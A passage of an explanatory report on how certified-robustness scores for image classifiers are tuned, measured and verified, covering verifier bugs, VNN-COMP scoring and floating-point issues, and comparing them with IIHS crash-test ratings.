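Mao and colleagues blame two habits. Verification takes a lot of computation, so researchers copy their rivals' scores from older papers, even if those papers used a weaker verifier or gave it less time. They also tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. A new method that scored 56% at 2/255 would have looked three points better than IBP, although IBP reaches the same score with proper tuning. If each new paper does this to the last one, the best published score keeps rising even when no method is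 better than the one before.

Copied figures can also disagree. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt paper lists SLL X-Large's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 55.7% at a perturbation limit of 72/255, while *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) lists it as 58.4%. Both papers give the model the same natural accuracy, and two researchers worked on both. The difference may be a correction, but using the higher figure would cut LipNeXt's lead over its best rival at that limit, among models trained without generated images, from 2.0 points to 0.8.

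Running methods in the same codebase with the same settings doesn't guarantee that each is tuned equally well. Melis and colleagues reran their closest competitor, CC-Dist, in the CTBench code with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. At 2/255 it reached 59.80%, compared with its published 64.60%. AD-CERT leads by about half a point on the published figures and by more than five points in the rerun. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might close some of the gap.

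Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, correct CTBench itself in the same way, objecting that it tuned each method for certified accuracy alone. They tried 300 configurations per method and test setting and kept the Pareto front, the set of configurations where neither natural nor certified accuracy could rise without the other falling. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, reached almost six points more natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 than anyone had reported. At 8/255, all four main methods had a place on the combined front, and the two oldest, IBP and CROWN-IBP, were the best choice for a user who wants higher natural accuracy, a pattern that a list with one number per method could not show.

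Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test set in their main experiments, to keep the results comparable with earlier papers. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, tuning on a fifth of the training pictures instead, every front got worse. Part of the drop may come from having fewer pictures left to train on, but they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. The certificates on the test pictures are still valid, but a buyer should expect a smaller share of new pictures to be certified, even if they are of exactly the same kind.

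### Robust or merely provable

At 2/255, the attack-trained network in the first section had the best adversarial accuracy and almost no certified accuracy. At 8/255, the contrast is larger with EDAC, an improved form of the same kind of training. These are the CTBench results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Natural | Certified | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
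| PGD (standard adversarial training) | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| EDAC | 79.0% | about 0% | 42.5% |

A buyer who picks MTL-IBP because of its certificates gets wrong labels on 46% of ordinary pictures instead of 21%. MTL-IBP also does worse than EDAC against the tested attacks. In return, the buyer knows that no attack within the limit, including those not yet invented, can push accuracy on the test pictures below 35.4%. EDAC's 42.5% could fall if someone finds a better attack, as happened to defensive distillation. Compared with PGD, MTL-IBP loses natural accuracy but no measured robustness.

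Whether MTL-IBP's guarantee justifies its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a new attack fools EDAC every time. MTL-IBP then gets more pictures right overall only if attackers have altered more than 41% of them, because EDAC is much better on the rest. That comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for something like a security gate. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, MTL-IBP is the better choice once 0.7% of pictures are attacked. If today's attacks are already about as strong as attacks can be, EDAC is better however common they are.

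The "about 0%" for EDAC, like the same figure at 2/255, comes from only ten pictures, and zero out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, which introduced CC-Dist, tested 500 pictures and gave the verifier 600 seconds for each. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 1.2% of them for an adversarially trained network at 2/255 and none at 8/255, although these networks resisted attacks on 73% and 42% of the full test set. The near-zero figure is therefore about right for CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the verifier certified 17.4% for an adversarially trained network, whereas CTBench had again reported about zero from ten pictures. The networks differ, but at a rate of 17.4%, a sample of ten would contain no certifiable picture about 15% of the time.

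Even a well-measured score of zero means only that the verifier didn't finish. Measurements by Mao and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't finish because many ReLUs can switch on or off within the region around a picture, which increases the number of cases it may have to consider. On MNIST at a limit of 0.1, they found that a network trained with IBP had about a third as many of these ReLUs as one trained with EDAC.

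One could object that networks whose robustness can't be proved probably have weaknesses that current attacks miss. The attacks found almost all of MTL-IBP's weaknesses, since its adversarial accuracy is only 0.6 points above its certified accuracy, and this is some evidence that the attacks are good. But Mao and colleagues point out that networks with fewer switching units are also easier to attack efficiently, so the attacks may miss more on EDAC, though nobody knows how much more.

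The price of provability varies a great deal between tasks. Melis and colleagues' teachers and students make a good comparison because both have the same architecture, and only the student has to be provable:

| Test set and L-infinity limit | Natural, teacher → student | Adversarial, teacher → student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% → 99.3% | 99.0% → 98.6% | 98.5% |
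| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% → 98.9% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% → 79.2% | 72.4% → 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% → 53.7% | 42.0% → 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% → 40.1% | 33.2% → 31.1% | 28.2% |

Requiring a proof of robustness barely reduces accuracy on handwritten digits, so a buyer with a task that simple might as well insist on one. On small colour photographs at 8/255, it reduces natural accuracy by 20 points. Most commercial image tasks are probably closer to the photographs.

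A high certified rank doesn't predict other kinds of reliability very well. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on digits with 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training data. Certified training helped a lot with some corruptions and did serious harm with others, such as changes in brightness. The methods' ranking by certified accuracy was not strongly related to their ranking on the corrupted digits.

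### What the proofs cost to run

The rankings don't list computation, though the methods differ enormously in how much they need. With bound propagation, the seller does nearly all of it before delivery. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and lowered individual scores a little, but the same configurations stayed on the Pareto front. In a ranking that mixes verification budgets, a seller with more computers can gain places by verifying for longer. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that researchers aim instead for networks that need little computation to verify.

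Such a network runs as fast as any other of its size once delivered. But its certificates cover only the test pictures, and a buyer who wants a certificate for a new picture may have to wait minutes for the verifier. LipNeXt and similar networks avoid this wait because a single run gives both the label and the certified radius.

Randomized smoothing takes the most computation in use, since the customer has to process many noisy copies of the input for every answer. With 10,000 copies, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds on a high-end graphics card to certify one CIFAR-10 picture with denoised smoothing, and 23 seconds with their dual method. At 14 seconds each, certifying all 10,000 test pictures takes 39 hours, or more than two weeks with the standard 100,000 copies. On ImageNet, each copy passes through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. *Certified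 Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* proposes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion-based ones. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is lower than theirs, so a buyer who reads only the ranking would pass it over, even for a product that has to answer quickly.

### When a lead is just noise

Researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, as Hu, Leino and colleagues note. With 500 images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points. If two vendors each draw their own 500 images, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 6 points.

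Many advertised leads are smaller than that. Sun and colleagues report a 9.1% advantage for dual smoothing over its closest competitor on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, but this is the relative difference between scores of 33.6% and 30.8%. All their ImageNet scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests they tested on 500 pictures. If so, the lead is 14 pictures. At a radius of 1.0, the lead is 7 points, or 35 pictures, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

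Comparisons are much more precise when both models are tested on the same pictures, because certified models tend to fail on the same ones. At a limit of 0.3, all six certified training methods in CTBench failed on 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. If the methods had failed independently, all six would have failed together on almost no digits. Suppose that on a shared set of 500 pictures, model A certifies 25 that model B doesn't, and B certifies 10 that A doesn't. A's lead is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3, so it is probably real. The same lead on two separate samples would be very weak evidence that A is better. To calculate the margin for a shared set, a buyer needs each model's result on every picture, which a ranking doesn't give.

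Using the full test set doesn't remove all the noise, because training the same network again with different random numbers gives a different score. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports averages over six training runs. At 8/255, CC-Dist certified 35.05% ± 0.50 and the method it builds on certified 34.89% ± 0.39, so the paper doesn't claim an improvement in certified accuracy there. With that much variation, someone who trained the same network ten times and published the best run could expect to gain about 0.7 points over the average run, which is more than MTL-IBP's published lead of 0.47 over IBP at this limit.

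Few comparisons account for variation between runs. Melis and colleagues list CC-Dist at 35.52%, half a point above its six-run average, and AD-CERT at 35.84%. AD-CERT got 35.60% in a rerun with the same settings. If a buyer awarded the contract to the method with the highest score at 8/255, the choice between these two would depend largely on luck.

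## Whether the certificate is true, and who checks

To trust a certified score, a buyer has to know whether the verifier is sound, whether the network it checked is the one that runs in the product, and who ran the check. Mistakes on any of these points can raise the score, so a seller has little reason to look for them.

### When a verifier proves something false

If a verifier is unsound, certified accuracy can be far above the true robust accuracy. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) tested other researchers' certifier, which bounds a network's Lipschitz constant. It gave one model that reads handwritten digits a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 limit of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that limit for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, so the model's true robust accuracy was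 at most about 13%. The method had been proved on paper, but the program had a bug that anyone who chose the model's weights could exploit. A dishonest company could have put such a model online, and customers who checked it with the same certifier would have got the same 98% figure.

Leading verifiers have had bugs too. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test for them from 26 small networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. They made each network in three steps:

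1. They drew 20 random inputs and, for ten of them, chose a random altered version just inside the limit.
2. They trained the network to mislabel those altered versions by a very small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else.
3. They ran strong attacks and discarded every planted counterexample that the attacks found.

A verifier that reports a proof for any of the 206 remaining cases must be wrong. The inputs without a planted counterexample are there so that developers can't assume every case is false. Zhou and colleagues ran four research verifiers, one of them in two versions:

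| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 of 206 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 of 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 |

(The last two could not process one type of network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made only 7 and 4 mistakes with a different way of splitting problems into cases.)

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both calculate bounds with a software package named auto_LiRPA. It mishandled average pooling, a step that replaces each patch of a picture with its average. The package assumed that the patches lie exactly side by side, and when they didn't, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem with an outside solver, but the exact cause was still unknown when Zhou and colleagues wrote.

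Bugs like these can go unnoticed for years because a false proof is hard to detect. When a verifier reports that a property fails, it supplies a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it. When it reports a proof, the only simple test is to attack the network and look for a counterexample, but attacks miss many of them. The verifiers themselves found few of the planted counterexamples.

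Researchers usually compare several verifiers instead, but this works only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, the annual contest between verifiers, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. No other tool could refute any of them during the contest, and the organizers only later found that the proofs were unsound. Comparison also fails when two verifiers share code, as the auto_LiRPA bug shows.

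Developers also tend to investigate when a bug makes their verifier miss proofs, because its score drops. A bug that adds false proofs looks like progress, and it can raise the score substantially. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255. α,β-CROWN gave up on another 6.6% of the test pictures after 1,000 seconds each. A verifier that wrongly reported all of those as proved would raise the score to 72.6%, and few attacks would contradict it. For a wider version of the same network, the score would rise from 60.3% to 74.6%.

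### What the competition rewards

VNN-COMP's scoring discourages false proofs. A correct answer, which can be a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer costs 150, and "unknown" earns 0. If a tool is right with probability p, it can expect

10p − 150(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is above 150/160, or 93.75%, so a tool that is 90% sure should abstain. A vendor's certified accuracy has no such penalty. A false certificate adds as much to it as a true one, so guessing always pays unless somebody checks.

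The organizers usually don't know the right answers either, which weakens the penalty. They count a proof as wrong only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance that another tool refutes the guess is below 6.25%, even if the guess is probably false.

Participants can also propose benchmarks for the contest and vote on them. A benchmark enters the main ranking if at least half of the participants vote for it, and a secondary ranking if it gets a single vote. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed at least six of the 24 benchmarks in the main ranking for 2026, though α,β-CROWN came first or joint first on only three of those six. Relying on participants is partly unavoidable, since few other people know which problems are hard but solvable. But if vendors of certified models voted on test sets and limits, they would probably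 favour those on which their own models did well.

In 2025 the contest's organizers had to decide how precisely a counterexample must violate a property, because they had found that rounding could make the same counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings in their report on that year's contest. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organizers' machines. The second allowed an error of one millionth, so it accepted more counterexamples and rejected more proofs. NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth in the first ranking, and they swapped places in the second.

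The change had the largest effect on SobolBox, whose wrong answers rose from 55 to 437. SobolBox searches for violations instead of constructing proofs, and if it finds none, it may report the property as proved. Its developer openly describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the exact rule, the organizers accepted 1,122 of its "proved" answers, and at most 4.7% of all such answers were wrong, so guessing improved its score. The tolerant rule turned 382 of the accepted answers into wrong ones. Some of these may still have been correct, because a counterexample that works only with a tolerance does not refute the original property.

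For 2026 the organizers tightened the check. The counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the stated limits, and the organizers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample earns points and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it still earns points, but no other tool loses any. This is fairer to a verifier that has proved a narrowly true statement, but it also lets a false proof go unpenalized if the only known counterexamples are borderline.

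Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The results for eight of them in the main ranking were:

| Tool | Score | Problems solved (of 3,373) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
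| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so most of its 955 wrong answers are probably not false proofs.

Vibecheck came second with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This is encouraging, but the table lists an answer as wrong only if someone has refuted it.

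A tool's score on a benchmark can't fall below zero, which limited the penalty for NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers. It gave 86 of them on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where it also solved 963 problems. The first 65 wrong answers cancelled the 9,630 points from those problems, and the other 21 had no effect on its score. If it had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth. A tool that is unlikely to earn points on a benchmark can guess on every problem without risk, which the 93.75% threshold was supposed to prevent.

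The vision transformers were in the contest again in 2026. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN came next with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Because the organizers scale each score to the best tool's result, α,β-CROWN's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 61.5. ACT may well be right, and it has a built-in check that compares its bounds with the outputs of sampled inputs. But Marabou had the same perfect result on these problems in 2023, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest. A buyer deciding whether to believe the 77 extra proofs has little to go on except the developers' reputation.

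### The network that actually runs

Most proofs are about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the customer's computer rounds at nearly every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that this difference in arithmetic made every verifier they tested unsound for networks as deployed.

How much rounding matters depends on who made the model. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined the certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote to replace the faulty one. Its own calculations are exact, but it assumes that the network's are too. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, far below the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray also attacked every certified test image at the standard radii and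 refuted no certificates. Customers of an honest seller can probably ignore rounding on models like these.

The result was different when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. The three altered models each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but at the standard radii, at least 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of their respective certificates on test images were false. The certifier could not detect the changes. A buyer who doesn't trust the seller therefore needs a certificate that accounts for rounding.

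Murray also provides one. The method adds a term to the usual Lipschitz check on the winning class's lead over each rival. With ε as the limit and K as the fastest rate at which that lead can change, the new check is

lead > K × ε + allowance for rounding

The allowance must cover the rounding errors for every input within the limit, since the attacker may choose any of them. The method rejects all the certificates that Murray had refuted, takes milliseconds per input, and lowers certified accuracy only slightly on all the tested models except the one for CIFAR-10. Its main limitations are that it covers only fairly simple networks and assumes standard rounding. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is an ordinary Python program without such a proof.

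Another approach is to verify the code that carries out the network's calculations, including rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. The verifiers left most problems unresolved, and about 3% of their verdicts were wrong.

Companies also change their models after testing them. They may retrain a model on new data or store its numbers in a shorter format to make it cheaper to run. The old certificates don't cover the new version, even if the product's name stays the same. In Murray's tests, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers raised the largest radius with a known false certificate from 0.000002 to 0.009, which is still small next to the standard radii. A dishonest seller can also have one set of weights verified and ship another.

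### Ten false certificates in ten thousand

With randomized smoothing, even a bug-free program run by an honest seller can produce false certificates, up to about 10 per 10,000 inputs on average at the usual α = 0.001. In these cases, the random sample of noisy copies was more favourable than the true vote shares. Even then, an attack within the stated radius may fail, because the formula assumes the worst possible base classifier.

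A buyer who wants 99.9% confidence that none of the 10,000 certificates overstates its radius can ask for α = 0.0000001, which limits the chance of any overstatement to at most 10,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.001. This stricter setting reduces the certified radii only slightly. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.632 to 0.627. The largest certifiable radius falls from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

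The value of α applies to one run that the seller committed to in advance. Suppose the seller certifies each picture K times with fresh noise and reports the largest radius. The chance that at least one of the K runs overstates the radius can be as high as 1 − (1 − α)^K:

| Runs per picture | Chance of a false certificate (at most) | False certificates per 10,000 (at most, on average) |
|---|---|---|
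| 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 952 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6,323 |

The data sheet would still list "α = 0.001", and the published certificates would not show the other runs. A seller that stops sampling as soon as the count looks good causes the same problem.

Repeating the entire test and publishing the best run inflates the score less, because lucky and unlucky pictures mostly cancel out within each run. If false certificates are as common as α allows, their number typically varies by about 3 from an average of 10, so the best of 20 runs might contain about 16 false certificates.

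The radii are also less wrong than they might appear from the table. For example, a seller might use only 100 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 on a picture with a p_A of 0.93. The true vote share supports a radius of 0.74, but a typical run certifies only about 0.45 because the confidence bound allows a wide margin for sampling error. Over 1,000 runs, there is about an even chance that all 100 copies agree in at least one run, which gives a radius of 0.75. That exceeds the true value by only 0.01, since nearly all of the increase uses up the safety margin. With the standard 100,000 copies, the margin is much smaller, and the whole gain from repeated runs is about 0.01 for a picture with a p_A of 0.9.

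Rerunning therefore harms comparisons more than safety. A seller who reruns the test can outscore an honest rival with an equally robust model, especially when both use few noisy copies. If the seller discloses the number of runs, dividing α by that number restores the stated confidence. A simpler fix is for the buyer to choose the random seed, which determines the noise, after the seller hands over the model, so that the seller can't try several seeds and keep the best.

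### Proofs that others can check

For verifiers that work by case-splitting, the most thorough remedy is to have them produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that records the tree of cases it considered, along with the numbers that rule out a counterexample in each. A much simpler program, the proof checker, then goes through the tree and recomputes weighted sums. If rounding errors caused the verifier to make a mistake in some case, the check fails there and the user gets a warning, so the buyer no longer has to trust the verifier or the person who ran it.

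The main difficulty is the size of the proofs. One input is enough to refute a false claim of robustness, but there is no known way to write a short proof of every true one. Such a method would imply that NP = coNP, which few theorists believe. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) presents methods for shrinking proofs by removing facts that the verifier derived but did not need. The best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but makes verification take 7% to 20% longer.

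*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that producing proofs also slows the verifier, because it uses more memory and requires turning off some optimizations that the proof format doesn't support. One such optimization replaces the network with a simpler one that allows at least every output the original can produce. The paper proposes a two-part proof, in which the first part shows that the property holds for the simpler network and the second shows that the simpler network allows every output of the original. If this works on large networks, buyers could get checkable proofs without giving up as much speed, but the paper presents it as work in progress.

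The buyer still has to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. Researchers have also checked Marabou's proofs with a checker written in Imandra, a programming language in which they can prove the checker correct. Even then, a proof about the mathematical network can't guarantee that the network running on the customer's hardware behaves the same way.

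One can instead prove the verifier's own code correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. They estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, and the large verifiers change every year. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved the correctness of one core component of the verifier VERAPAK, the part that divides a problem into smaller regions. Their proof doesn't cover the programs that do the actual proving and refuting, which users can swap for others. Even conventional software with a formal proof has had bugs in the parts the proof didn't cover.

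The organizers of VNN-COMP name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. If they had already required proofs, ACT would have had to submit one for each of the 200 vision transformer problems, and someone might have caught the 2023 mistake during the contest. Until proofs are mandatory, a buyer who wants checkable ones has to accept a slower verifier and probably a lower score.

### Repeating the check elsewhere

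An independent rerun is less thorough but possible today. VNN-COMP's organizers run every tool themselves on rented computers of equal cost, so no participant can invent results or take extra time. They also published their evaluation platform, partly because running so many tools had become expensive. The time limits for the 2026 problems total 147.5 hours per tool.

Repeating the seller's calculation with the same verifier catches invented or cherry-picked results but repeats any bug in the verifier. A second verifier with separate code is a better check, and good ones now exist. In the 2026 benchmark on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 problems and Vibecheck proved 125. If an AI agent can help two people write a competitive verifier in two months, independent checks should become cheaper, although tools built on the same published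 methods may share those methods' mistakes.

Weaker verifiers are less useful for this purpose. PyRAT proved only 88 of the same problems, so it would have left at least 39 of α,β-CROWN's proofs unconfirmed. An auditor should not count an "unknown" result as evidence against the seller.

The buyer can also test the seller's verifier by mixing in networks with planted counterexamples, as Zhou and colleagues did. A single false proof would be enough to reject the verifier. Passing is weaker evidence, since the auto_LiRPA bug appeared only on networks with a particular kind of pooling. The planted cases should therefore use the same types of layer as the product.

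### Tying the certificate to a version

Whoever runs the check, the certificate should identify exactly what it covers. It can identify the model by a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the weights file and changes if any weight changes. A customer can then confirm in seconds that the delivered file is the one the verifier checked. The certificate should also name the number format, the hardware, the software that runs the network, and the verifier's version and time limit.

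VNN-COMP already works much like this. For 2026, its organizers published the exact version of most tools and fixed the versions of the software that checks counterexamples. They acknowledge that this makes results reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for every machine, because another computer may round differently. A certificate tied to one type of hardware is also less useful to a customer who wants to run the model on several types, or whose cloud provider may replace the machines without notice.

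The hash proves little for an online service, because the customer never sees the file. An auditor with access to the seller's servers would have to confirm repeatedly that the certified version is the one answering requests.

Strict versioning also adds a lot of computation to each update, since every change to the weights requires new certificates. With denoised smoothing and the standard number of noisy copies, one graphics card would take more than a week to certify a model on the CIFAR-10 test set, so a company that updated its model every week would replace each version before certification finished.

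## Ratings earned by test: crash safety, emissions and credit

Carmakers and bond issuers have competed on ratings for decades, so their scores can be compared with what later happened on the roads and in the markets. Crash ratings did a lot of good even though carmakers designed for the tests. CO2 test results for European cars improved much faster than their emissions on the road, and thousands of top-rated mortgage securities turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

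### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit that crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Car insurers pay for all its work, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), and they save money when fewer people get hurt. For its own regular tests, IIHS buys the cars from dealers (IIHS, *About our tests*), so a carmaker can't send in a specially strengthened one.

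Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, estimate from Texas registrations that the IIHS Top Safety Pick award raises demand for a model by about 11%. IIHS changes the award criteria in most years, so a car with the same test results may win one year and not the next. These changes let Duong and Scott separate the award's effect from that of the car's safety, although part of the 11% probably comes from the advertising that follows an award.

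By 2012, virtually all cars had a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars involved a smaller part of the front. IIHS therefore added the small-overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a crash. At first, only about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

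Carmakers reacted quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. However, IIHS had noticed that some cars had reinforcements only on the driver's side, as the car-shopping site Cars.com reported in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, repeated the crash on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that were all rated good for the driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings the passenger's side would have received:

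| Vehicle | Structure looks the same on both sides? | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | yes | good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | yes | acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | yes | acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | yes | acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | no | marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | yes | marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | no | poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. The Forester and the CX-5 also held up much worse on the passenger's side, although they looked symmetrical even after engineers removed the bumper covers. Their makers had probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of thickness on the driver's side, differences that aren't visible.

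It would be unfair to call all of this gaming, because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, and every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Some asymmetry is also natural, because the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell. But when IIHS crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side at the older 40% overlap, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run the 40% test on the right side of the car, but only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that carmakers protect both sides when both are tested.

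IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017 and required a rating of at least acceptable for its top 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars were rated good. They aren't strictly comparable with the SUVs, but many of the cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test. By 2023, nearly every vehicle tested was rated good on both sides.

Each new test also shows how carmakers do on a crash they weren't designing for. *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?*, Luu's blog analysis of 12 makes, found that only Volvo had done well on the driver's side before the small-overlap rating existed. Volvo was already running such crashes itself. Mercedes, BMW and Tesla improved both sides after the driver's-side test, without waiting for the passenger's-side test.

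The same thing happened in the back seat, where carmakers rarely fitted the better airbags and belts they put in front. The original 40% test used only a driver dummy. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* reports that in vehicles from model year 2007 onward, the risk of a fatal injury was 46% higher for belted people in the back than for those in front. IIHS points out elsewhere that the front had become safer, not that the back had become more dangerous. When IIHS added a rear dummy in 2022, only four of 13 midsize SUVs earned a good rating. Hyundai then fitted better rear belts to its Sonata sedan, and the 2025 model got the highest score, according to Michigan Public (2026).

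### How many lives the crash ratings saved

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. For each test, they calculated how much lower the death rate was in good-rated vehicles than in all the others. If this reduction is E, the share of good-rated vehicles has risen from G₀ to G, and F people died in a given year, then

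lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

For example, if 1,000 people died, good-rated vehicles had a 20% lower death rate, and their share had risen from 10% to 60%, the cars' improvement saved about 114 lives that year. The totals differ enormously between tests:

| Test and starting year | Lives saved | Reduction in death rate, belted occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Front, 40% overlap (1995) | 24,920 | 19% |
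| Side (2003) | 18,224 | 47% |
| Front, 25%, driver's side (2012) | 3,592 | 20% |
| Roof strength (2009) | 1,432 | 19% |
| Front, 25%, passenger's side (2017) | 185 | 3% |

IIHS is judging its own work here, and the death rates are mostly not adjusted for differences between drivers, even though careful drivers may prefer good-rated cars. An earlier IIHS study that adjusted for drivers and vehicle weight found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, so the 20% for the driver-side test may be too high. For the original frontal test, Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) also found generally lower death rates in better-rated cars, but not in every group of vehicles. The government was also tightening its own standards during these years, which Schumacher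 and colleagues tried to account for by comparing only vehicles with similar safety equipment.

Even if the true figure is half as large, the ratings did far more good than the uneven reinforcement did harm. The passenger-side figure is small partly because that test is new and the seat is often empty. Most of the benefit came from the early, crude tests, when many cars lacked some basic protection.

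IIHS keeps its ratings useful by replacing or dropping tests that have become too easy. In the original side test, 99% of rated vehicles earned a good rating, yet people were still dying in side crashes. In 2021 IIHS replaced the 3,300-pound barrier moving at 31 mph with a 4,200-pound one at 37 mph, which involves 82% more energy. It dropped the roof test in 2022 because nearly all vehicles passed and federal law by then required something similar. New tests can also need correction. The first scoring rules for the rear dummy rewarded a high shoulder-belt position that gave no real benefit, and fixing them lowered the ratings of eight vehicles.

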